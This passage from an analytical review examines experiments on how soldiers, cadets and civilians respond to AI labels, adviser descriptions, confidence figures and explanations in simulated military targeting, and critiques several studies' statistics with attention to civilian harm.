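The cadets ignored the labels even though they made many mistakes about the camera, which had an unusual shape. The researchers' model for the clear footage estimates that, when a person in military clothing had an incorrect label, cadets decided correctly 94% of the time if the person held a rifle but only 32% if the person held the camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. In the blurred footage, the figure for the camera was 20%.

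The paper nevertheless describes the cadets as hesitant to shoot. It reports that in the clear footage they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. These figures conflict with the model. They fit the model and the overall accuracy much better if they mean that 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were correct, and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot. If so, about three in ten of their shots in the clear footage were at someone holding a camera or a phone.

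The cadets therefore trusted what they saw over the labels, even when they had misread the footage. They usually remained confident in their wrong decisions, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. A correct label could have saved the person with the camera, but the cadets had little reason to rely on the labels, because about half of those in the experiments were wrong. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a journal article on the same experiments by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, adds that the briefing had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and that people may prefer their own senses to an unfamiliar tool.

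The null result is evidence against the idea that a label will sway anyone who sees it. Dobos and colleagues point out that enthusiasts and critics of military AI both tend to assume that soldiers will give weight to its output, and these cadets apparently gave it very little. But the experiment was too imprecise to show that labels have no effect. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, replacing an incorrect label with a correct one in the clear footage could have changed the chance of sparing the person with the camera from 32% to anything from about 21% to about 53%.

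The model also estimates a single effect of labels for armed and unarmed people together. If a false label of "rifle" on a camera made cadets more likely to shoot, while a false label of "camera" on a rifle made no difference, the combined estimate would understate the effect that matters most for civilians. Other findings suggest that labels might matter in harder conditions. An earlier pilot by the same team suggested some influence. When the footage was blurred, fewer cadets said the labels had no effect on them, and reports that an incorrect label had negatively affected a decision rose from 34.2% to 45.2%.

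This experiment comes closer than most to a yes on all three questions. It compared displays, included wrong labels and let participants shoot unarmed people, some in civilian clothes. However, its participants were cadets rather than serving targeting staff, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues do not report separately how the labels affected decisions about unarmed civilians.

### When the right answer is nearly always yes

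The cadets met armed and unarmed people equally often, but a real list of nominations may contain far more fighters than civilians. A laboratory task with no military content gives some idea of how that imbalance affects judgement. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett asked 56 students to accept short bars and reject long ones as quickly and accurately as possible. The display could add a colour-coded recommendation that was right 95% of the time, a line marking the boundary between short and long, or both. Long bars made up half the total for one group and a tenth for the other.

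The line did not help participants use the recommendation more efficiently, as judged by speed and accuracy together. This result does not show that display design has no effect. Participants were better at telling short bars from long ones with both the line and the recommendation than with neither, scoring 2.14 against 1.73 on a standard measure of sensitivity, but the recommendation slowed them down.

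The share of long bars, by contrast, had a strong effect. When long bars were rare, participants answered in 0.46 seconds on average instead of 0.74. They also leaned heavily towards "accept", and none of the displays reduced this bias. Standard formulas suggest that, at average sensitivity, this bias would raise the share of long bars they wrongly accepted from about one in six to about one in three.

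An operator reviewing the earlier invented list of 90 fighters and 10 civilians is in a similar position, because approval would be correct for 90 of the 100 people. If the same lean occurs in targeting, clearer marks on the screen may do little to correct it. The bar experiment is weak evidence on that point because the recommendation appeared on average 0.68 seconds after the bar, when a typical participant in the group with few long bars had already answered. Kneeland and colleagues varied the display and included wrong advice, but did not measure outcomes for civilians.

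### A cue that waits to see what the operator misses

Most cues appear wherever the software detects something, whether or not the operator has already seen it. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested a system that checks where the operator is looking before it shows a cue. The 25 participants, mostly students with military training, each played a mission commander protecting a convoy with the help of three simulated drone operators. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If they did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the system showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink.

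Participants scored significantly higher with the cues, on a scale that combined the convoy's health, the time taken and reports of late strikes. But the gain appeared only among those who did the session without cues first. Jei and colleagues suggest that practice may have helped them use the cues better. Practice and the cues may also have each helped by a similar amount. The two benefits would then add up for participants who had the cues second and cancel out for those who had them first, which is roughly what the study found. The cues did not significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption, and 88% of participants said they had not noticed them.

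Jei and colleagues varied the interface, but their study reports no wrong cues and no civilian casualties. The simulated system had a full record of the events the commander had missed. Real software could not point to a gunman it had failed to detect, but it could record that an analyst had never looked at a doorway and prompt the analyst to check it. The study did not test that kind of cue.

A designer also has to choose how much to mark. Jei and colleagues describe an experiment by Frame and others (2022) on scenes from military intelligence. One tool highlighted every person and vehicle, while the other highlighted only the most relevant elements, including weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the selective tool. But selective highlighting depends on a judgement about what matters, and a tool that does not highlight signs of civilian life, such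 as laundry or a parked school bus, could make the operator less likely to notice them.

### When a cue changes the decision

The effects and null results form a rough pattern in which pointers seem to matter most when the object is hard to find. People looking for tumours or searching grids of 100 items had a difficult search, and the convoy commanders had several large displays to watch. The soldiers in headsets had only four places to check, and the Australian cadets watched one person walk into view. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause.

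Operators can treat a cue as a verdict only if it gives them information relevant to the decision and they have some reason to trust it. The yellow boxes did not distinguish friends from enemies, and the Australian labels were right about half the time. These labels had little effect, which is consistent with Rovira's simulation, where wrong advice did less damage when the aid was less reliable. The cue must also appear before the operator has decided, and it probably has more influence on someone who has no time to check it.

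On most of these points, an analyst searching hours of drone footage for small, distant figures is more vulnerable to a false label than the cadets were. The search is harder, the analyst may have less time for each decision, and if the labels are usually right, the analyst has good reason to believe the next one. The Australian result is therefore weak evidence that such an analyst would ignore a false label on a civilian.

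## Presenting the adviser as an AI, a human analyst or a robot

An interface usually describes the adviser as well as labelling people and objects. Christo's score of seven might appear under the heading "risk model" or as the assessment of an intelligence officer, perhaps with a note that the source has passed extensive tests. A designer could also give the system a voice and a face. The evidence against Christo is the same in every version, but the operator may treat it differently. Researchers can measure the effect by giving people equally good advice and varying only the description of its source.

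### Why a careful operator might look at the source

Weighing advice by its source isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose an operator working alone identifies people correctly 70% of the time, and an adviser disagrees with one of those identifications. If fighters and civilians are equally common, and the operator and the adviser make their mistakes independently, then:

chance that the adviser is right = *r*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)]

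Here *a* is the operator's accuracy and *r* is the adviser's. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, it has a 63% chance of being right in this disagreement, and the operator should switch. If it is right 60% of the time, the chance is 39%, and the operator should not switch. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should switch only if the adviser is more accurate.

A label such as "extensively tested" changes what the operator believes about *r*. This helps if the label is true, but if the adviser is no better than a coin toss, the same reasoning leads the operator to replace correct answers with wrong ones. The formula also fails if the operator and the adviser share a source of error, for example if both relied on the same mistranslated message.

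### A robot whose advice was random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two pre-registered experiments (they recorded their predictions and methods in advance). Participants controlled an armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which one it had carried.

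Participants chose "enemy" or "civilian" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they repeated both steps. Finally, they fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot's software did not process the images. The robot disagreed with half of each participant's first answers regardless of whether they were right, so its advice was right half the time. Participants did not know this, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. Participants did not find out during the task whether their answers were right.

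| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

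Judging by the figures from the first experiment, about two in three reversals after a disagreement with the robot replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The robot disagreed only half the time, so accuracy fell less across all cases than in those with a disagreement, from 72% to roughly 63%.

The 41.3% in the second experiment is hard to reconcile with the other results. If participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45% of their final answers would have been right. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants were more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones, which should have raised the figure further. The results are consistent only if the first answers were unusually accurate when the robot disagreed.

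The robot's form had little effect. In the first experiment, 66 students sat near a life-sized humanoid with a moving face and arms, while 69 saw the same robot projected on a screen. Its physical presence made no significant difference. The second experiment compared three robots on participants' own screens. People reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking, gesturing humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a machine with cameras disagreed and spoke the same lines, and 65.1% when that machine gave its verdicts in a text box.

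The difference between speech and text was statistically significant for identifications. For decisions to kill, it was borderline with the humanoid and not significant with the talking machine. Replacing a talking robot with plain text might prevent three or four reversals in every hundred disagreements, but about 65 would remain.

"Overtrust" accurately describes the result, since the advice was random, but the participants may not have been careless. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. If those ratings reflect what they believed during the task, following the robot made sense to them. But they gave the ratings afterwards, and some may have rated the robot highly because they had followed it.

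The participants also could check the robot's advice only against their memory, and their confidence in it averaged only about 55 out of 100. In the first experiment, initial confidence averaged 66 among those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed and 49 among those who changed it. The participants were in much the same position as the analyst who cannot read Christo's message, so their behavior is at most a weak example of automation bias.

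Participants resisted wrong advice to attack more than wrong advice to hold fire, which is somewhat reassuring for civilians. Those who had first answered "civilian" were less likely to change their minds than those who had first answered "enemy". In the researchers' models, the odds of reversing a decision about whether to kill were roughly twice as high after an initial "enemy" as after an initial "civilian".

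The experiments varied how the adviser was presented, included wrong advice and let participants kill simulated civilians, so the answer to all three questions is yes. But the participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real target identification. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as much to a confident stranger.

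### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, included a human adviser. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

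After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants completed ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds for each identification. The first five were easier. In the last five, a feature could be completely hidden, so the picture alone was no longer enough to determine the correct answer. After most rounds, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. About one in nine rounds were controls, in which participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

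The recommendation was presented as coming from either "a human analyst" or "an AI algorithm". The text described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or still undergoing it. The researchers randomly assigned both these descriptions and whether the advice was right. Advisers described as extensively tested were therefore no more accurate than those described as still in training, and neither did better than chance.

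Participants changed 23% of their answers. They switched most often for a human adviser when the adviser was extensively tested, but more often for an AI when it was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even a half-trained algorithm as safer than a half-trained analyst. The better testing record raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points for AI advice and 1.6 points for human advice.

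One of the paper's models estimates a larger effect of the AI label, 4.5 points, but it is poor evidence that people prefer advice from an AI. The model counts the control rounds, in which nobody could switch, as rounds without AI, which lowers the average for that group. Including them would have produced a gap of about 4.5 points even if people had followed humans and AI equally often.

People near the middle of an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the lowest scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. They interpret the result at the low end as aversion to AI, in the middle as automation bias and at the top as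 more balanced reliance.

Switching alone cannot support that interpretation, because half the advice was right. The paper's stronger evidence is how often a switch corrected a mistake instead of spoiling a right answer. Among people who had done badly in practice, corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% of switches after AI advice as AI background increased. Those with more AI background seem to have been better at choosing when to follow the algorithm.

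The task limits how far these results apply to targeting. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's. The study varied the description of the adviser and included wrong advice, but all the aircraft were military, so a mistake meant confusing friend with enemy and could not harm a civilian.

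### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether soldiers behave differently by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both sets of figures the paper reports. The rates are 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public in the summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the text. The paper does not explain why the tables and text differ.

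The breakdown by adviser uses the lower set.

| Description of the adviser | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Neither group responded significantly to whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is the right habit if testing records are honest. But the record in this experiment did not indicate accuracy, and the same habit would lead an officer to follow bad advice from a system with an impressive but irrelevant record. Tests on desert footage, for example, may be a poor guide to performance in a city.

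The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. Across all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

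The cadets made fewer errors of this kind, but West Point training is only one possible reason. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own answers. Adjusting for practice scores may leave much of this difference in skill unaccounted for, because five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets were also mostly male, more often studied science or engineering, and all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public had answered in 2022, before ChatGPT and similar chatbots became common. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot prove that training caused the cadets' lower error rate.

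The paper also reports algorithm aversion of about 45% in both groups, but this figure is probably far too high. The paper defines aversion as rejecting correct AI advice but counts the rounds in which participants did not switch to it. The totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about what they would be if they included every easier round with AI advice. If so, a participant who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the answer would count as averse.

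About half of the public's rounds should have had correct advice. If participants were already right in half of those, the true figure would be nearer 20%. It could be lower still for the cadets, who were better at the task. The groups may therefore appear equal because of how the paper counts aversion.

The same totals roughly indicate which group used the AI better. If half the advice was right, the public switched to a right answer about 80 times and to a wrong one 143 times, while the cadets switched to a right answer about 30 times and to a wrong one 20 times. The estimate of 30 could easily be off by ten, so it is plausible but not established that the cadets were better at choosing when to switch.

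### Israeli personnel on a replica targeting screen

The study closest to an actual targeting interface is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision support system used in military targeting, then tested it in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

As Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap was especially clear when expected collateral damage was high. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

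The second experiment gave participants more information. Each strike scenario came with three points of source data, according to a reader's comment on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). According to the abstract, such explanatory features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, while Shereshevsky writes that more detail eliminated the gap between human and AI advice.

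If the amount of detail varied only between the experiments, differences in participants or scenarios might also have contributed to the smaller gap in strike approvals between AI and human advice. Even if the gap disappeared completely, that wouldn't show that the extra data had made people more willing to act on the system's recommendations, because participants might only have approved fewer strikes on human advice.

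The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary describe a comparison between sources and mention no planted errors, so it is unclear whether any of the advice was factually wrong. The team's research plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the same kind of comparison, meant to test whether military personnel defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts.

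The finding of "no evidence of automation bias" counts against the idea that personnel prefer a machine's recommendation to a human's. But the experiments included no planted errors, so they could not show how often personnel would approve a strike on a person whom the system had wrongly labelled a fighter. *Black Box Warfare* varied the source of the advice and included expected civilian harm, but it is unclear whether it tested wrong advice.

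Shereshevsky describes it as a single study with clear limits, but argues that it challenges legal and ethical scholars' common assumption that operators will treat AI recommendations as orders and rubber-stamp them. His complaint that many of these scholars make this claim without data is fair. However, reports of very quick approvals in Gaza seem to support their assumption, and one reader of Schneier's post wondered whether people act differently when researchers are watching. A participant with no queue of targets or commander waiting may well be more cautious than an operator in the field.

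### Can people over-trust AI and avoid it?

The findings look contradictory partly because the studies measure different things. Holbrook and colleagues report reversals after the adviser disagreed, whereas the aircraft studies count switches across all rounds with advice. In both designs, the adviser should disagree with about half of the first answers, so the results can be put on a common measure.

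| Study | Answers changed across all rounds with advice | Human adviser compared with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, students | 30% | No human adviser |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online adults | 35% | No human adviser |
| Horowitz and Kahn, public | 23% | Depended on the claimed testing record |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 14% | No significant difference |
| *Black Box Warfare*, military personnel | Does not apply | More strikes approved on human advice |

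On this measure, the online volunteers still followed the robot more than the public followed the aircraft advisers, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between 67% and 23%. The cadets' 14% comes from the higher of their two sets of figures.

The robot experiments are consistent with the Israeli result, even with the remaining gap. Holbrook and colleagues compared reliance with the quality of the advice, while the Israeli study compared it with reliance on a human. If people follow a useless AI in 60% of disagreements and an equally useless human in 75%, they over-trust the AI and are also averse to it compared with the human. To detect both in one experiment, researchers would need a human adviser and some advice they knew was wrong.

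Differences between the tasks explain some of the variation, because people seem to rely more on advice when they have little other information. In the robot experiments, the symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, while the easier aircraft rounds gave people enough information to reach the answer themselves. Horowitz and Kahn also found that switching was about four percentage points more common in the harder rounds.

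The Israeli experiments fit this less neatly, because personnel there were more reluctant to act on AI advice when they had less information. The available choices may explain the difference. Participants with the robot had to choose between two answers, and the instructions warned that either mistake would cost civilian lives. Someone who doubts a strike recommendation can decline it, which may feel safer than approving it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Uncertainty could therefore make people more likely to follow an adviser when they must pick one of two answers, and less likely to when they can refuse to authorise a strike.

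Shereshevsky's preferred explanation is the high stakes, and he cites earlier research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings. His own study supports this, since the gap was larger when expected civilian harm was high. But high stakes alone cannot explain the whole pattern, because the volunteers who saw pictures of endangered children changed their answers more often than people sorting aircraft. Like the Israeli personnel, these volunteers resisted the advice more when it favoured killing.

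It is unclear whether military training explains the differences between these groups. Civilian volunteers followed the robot readily, whereas West Point cadets switched less than the public, and the Australian cadets in the earlier video experiment were hardly influenced by labels. But the military groups did not share a general distrust of AI, since the West Point cadets treated humans and algorithms almost identically, while the Israeli personnel preferred humans. The cadets may also have been less influenced because the Australians had watched the labels fail repeatedly and the West Point cadets were better than the public at the task. Only the aircraft studies gave soldiers and civilians the same task, and they did so three years apart.

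Attitudes toward AI may also matter. The West Point cadets disagreed, by a net 6.9 percentage points, that AI is more accurate than humans, while comparable members of the public agreed by a net 26.6 points. Yet the cadets were more likely than the public to see AI as useful and exciting. Liking a technology without expecting it to be right may be more useful to an operator than enthusiasm or distrust alone.

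### Preferring a human and catching an error

An operator who prefers human advice will approve fewer strikes when the screen names an AI as the source. This could look like careful checking even if the operator cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose three groups of operators review the earlier invented list of 90 fighters and 10 civilians, all recommended for attack.

| Group | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Total approved |
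|---|---|---|---|
| Told that a human made the list | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Told that an AI made it, and more reluctant in general | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Told that an AI made it, and better at spotting errors | 58 | 2 | 60 |

The last two groups approve the same number of strikes, so a study that reported only approval rates would find equal aversion in both. The reluctant group spares two more civilians than the group with the human label, but only because it approves a quarter fewer strikes of every kind. Civilians make up a tenth of approvals in both of these groups, compared with about 3% in the last group.

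General reluctance to trust a machine's advice can also harm civilians. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Greater trust in the system could have saved the people on board.

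Designers therefore have little reason to make operators suspicious of every AI recommendation, or to attribute the advice to a human so that operators accept more of it. The human label is also dangerous when an analyst has only passed on a score from the software, because a commander may then check the advice less carefully than if it were labelled "risk model".

The second Israeli experiment is promising for civilians if the extra data helped personnel reject weak nominations from either source. If the data only made the AI's nominations look better supported, it removed personnel's reluctance to accept them, which had spared some civilians by accident.

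## Confidence figures and explanations

Designers often add a confidence figure or extra source data, like that in the second Israeli experiment, to help operators judge a recommendation. Either could help operators spot bad advice or simply lead them to accept more advice, whether good or bad.

### What "90%" means

Suppose the software marks 100 nominations "90%". If the figure is accurate, about 90 of them are right and about 10 are wrong. Software is *calibrated* when this holds at every level, so that about 60 in every 100 nominations marked "60%" are right. Calibration describes groups of cases, so the figure doesn't show which ones are wrong. Christo's seven out of ten can't be read this way until someone finds out how many people with a seven belong to the opposing army.

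Calibrated figures don't always help an operator decide whom to check. If the software marks everyone on the earlier invented list of 90 fighters and 10 civilians as 90% likely to be a fighter, it is perfectly calibrated, but the operator has no reason to check one person before another. If it instead marks 50 people at 98% and the rest at 82%, and these figures are also calibrated, about one civilian is in the first group and nine are in the second. An operator with time to check only half the list then knows to check the second group.

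Testing calibration takes many cases with known answers. By chance alone, a perfectly calibrated system could easily get from 84 to 96 right out of 100 cases marked "90%", and an army may never learn the truth about that many of its targets. It also can't assume that the software's figures are sound. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), citing a 2017 paper by Guo and others, says that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and that many of their high-confidence predictions turn out to be wrong.

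People can learn to correct for misleading confidence figures if they find out how often the figures are misleading. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. Some saw figures that were too high, others saw figures that were too low, and a third group saw figures that were higher when the AI was less accurate. All three groups improved with practice, but they had immediate feedback, whereas an analyst who approves a strike may wait weeks to learn who died, or never find out.

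### Confident errors and old records

Suppose the software wrongly nominates two civilians, one marked "55%" and the other "95%". The 55% figure gives the operator a reason to check, but the nomination marked 95% looks the same as the correct ones at that level. If the system is calibrated, only 1 in 20 nominations marked 95% is wrong, but those are the errors that an operator who follows the figures is least likely to catch.

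An out-of-date record can produce this kind of error. Suppose the software matches a building in a satellite image to a database entry for a barracks and shows "97%". That figure may measure only how well the building matches the entry. If a fifth of entries that old are no longer true, the chance that the building is still a barracks is about 0.97 × 0.8, or 78%. The software can't allow for this unless it has the entry's age and data on how quickly such entries go out of date. A score based on a mistranslated message has the same problem if the software treats the translation as correct.

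If most entries in the database are recent, the confidence figures might be calibrated overall but far too high for the old entries. Showing operators the date when someone last confirmed a building's use would help them more than making the percentage more precise.

### Choosing between uninhabited vehicles

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested confidence information on a task with military features. In each of 200 missions, 131 undergraduates had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants learned after every mission whether they and the software had been right.

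For 67 of the participants, the software also labeled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had explained that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, 5 of the 50 "highly" confident recommendations were wrong, as were 20 of the 50 "somewhat" confident ones.

The researchers also varied transparency, meaning how much of the software's reasoning participants could see. The simpler display showed how much weight the software gave to each factor, such as fuel. The fuller one added which vehicle the software preferred on each factor, with graphs of its calculations. Tatasciore and colleagues report these averages:

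| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence label | 88% | 73% | 11.3 seconds |
| Confidence label | 89% | 72% | 11.1 seconds |
| "Somewhat confident" advice | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |
| "Highly confident" advice | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |
| Simpler display | 86% | 72% | 11.7 seconds |
| Fuller display | 91% | 73% | 10.7 seconds |

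The labels gave no overall benefit, although participants clearly used them. Participants were slower and more sceptical when a recommendation was marked "somewhat" confident, and quicker and more trusting when it was marked "highly" confident. These shifts roughly cancelled out. Of the 25 wrong recommendations in every 100 missions, participants with labels accepted about seven, five marked "somewhat" and two marked "highly". Participants without labels also accepted about seven.

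Trusting highly confident advice made sense for anyone trying to get the most missions right. Participants chose correctly in about 88% of the missions with such advice, and would have reached 90% by accepting every recommendation. In targeting, the same policy would mean approving a strike on every civilian the software had confidently mislabelled. An operator who considers killing a civilian much worse than missing a fighter should keep checking recommendations even when the software's confidence is high enough that someone counting only correct answers would stop.

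An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, had a better result. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But that aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing this. The same strategy would not have worked for Tatasciore's participants, because "somewhat confident" advice was still right more often than not. Confidence figures therefore seem most useful when they sharply separate right advice from wrong.

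The fuller display helped participants accept right advice, but it hardly changed how often they rejected wrong advice, even though it made the errors easier to find. For instance, when the software overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the graph. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2023), which reported an earlier experiment on the same kind of task, found that transparency helped people reject wrong advice from less reliable software, but not from more reliable software. Gegoff and colleagues thought people using the more reliable software might not have studied the extra information closely enough.

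Tatasciore and colleagues varied the interface and included wrong advice, but the experiment gave participants no way to harm a civilian. The participants were novices with only one task. The researchers suggest that confidence information might help more when people have other work to do and less time to check the advice.

### A threat estimate above a soldier's head

The US Army has tested confidence displays for decisions about whether to shoot. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) adapted the earlier headset experiment with yellow boxes, in which participants judged from an approaching soldier's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy. The box appeared either alone or with an estimate of the threat, shown in one of two ways. The *continuous* version was a bar that filled as the estimate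 rose from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The *discrete* version was a row of ten dots, with eight filled for an estimate of 75%. The researchers expected the dots to work best because earlier research had found that people understand "8 out of 10" more easily than a percentage.

Both estimates changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the soldier approached from either 50 or 75 metres away. The researchers tested 36 active-duty soldiers but analysed data from only 29, mainly because some had felt unwell or become drowsy.

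Neither estimate clearly affected errors overall. The interesting result was for soldiers in an unmixed uniform, whom participants could in principle identify correctly.

| Display | "Enemy" judgements that were wrong, near start | "Enemy" judgements that were wrong, far start |
|---|---|---|
| Box alone | 10% | 18% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 39% |
| Box and ten dots | 5% | 33% |

With the box alone, participants seemed careful about calling someone an enemy. About 34% to 38% of their "friendly" judgements were wrong, so they spared enemies by mistake more often than they shot friends. Gardony and colleagues attribute this to military training. When the soldier started far away and the screen showed an estimate, participants were wrong about as often when they said "enemy" as when they said "friendly". The researchers conclude that people trust the estimate more when they can't see well.

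If that is right, participants relied on the estimate most when it was least accurate. A points system encouraged them to act quickly, and they decided in 3.3 seconds on average, when a soldier who had started 75 metres away would still have been distant. They could have waited for a better view and a better estimate.

The evidence for this is weak, though. The margin of error for distant soldiers is 6% to 34% with the box alone and 20% to 47% with the dots, and the paper doesn't directly compare the displays on this measure. The margin printed for the bar can't be correct, because it doesn't include the bar's result. The larger error rates could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance.

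The experiment varied the interface and used estimates that were unreliable at first, but the paper doesn't report how often they favoured the wrong answer. Civilians appeared only in a separate window-watching task, but a wrong "enemy" judgement meant shooting a friendly soldier, which resembles mistakenly shooting a civilian.

### Evidence to check, or reasons to agree

Explanations can also make advice more convincing without making it easier to check. Suppose the screen shows Christo's score and adds, "His contacts, calls and movements are typical of a member." This explanation makes a seven seem reasonable, but the operator can't test it. If the operator could open the six calls and the three camera images, they might find that all the calls were to one cousin and that the camera faces the bakery where Christo works.

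The most useful recent experiments on explanations come from outside the military. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI gave each participant a verdict on 16 cars and was correct on 75% of them. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

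| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

As with operator C, participants made more correct decisions overall, which hid the fact that they also accepted wrong advice more often. They were simply agreeing with the AI more, which improved their scores because it was right three times out of four, and they would have scored highest by accepting all of its advice.

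The separate verdicts significantly increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice. The explanations significantly increased acceptance of right advice, while acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3% across the displays, a difference that could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, because the explanations' effect didn't differ significantly between the two.

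The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign of accuracy. Yet when participants could see that the verdicts agreed, they accepted 75% of the wrong advice, up from 62.5%. Seeing a disagreement made almost no difference.

A targeting screen could easily create the same false reassurance. Suppose it shows that Christo's phone records, his contacts and the camera sightings all suggest he is a member. If the software has linked him to someone else's SIM card, the phone records aren't his, and the sources agree partly because of that mistake. In the car experiment, both verdicts came from the same AI model, so they could share its errors.

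In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Four of the verdicts were wrong. All participants could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third had no explanation. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

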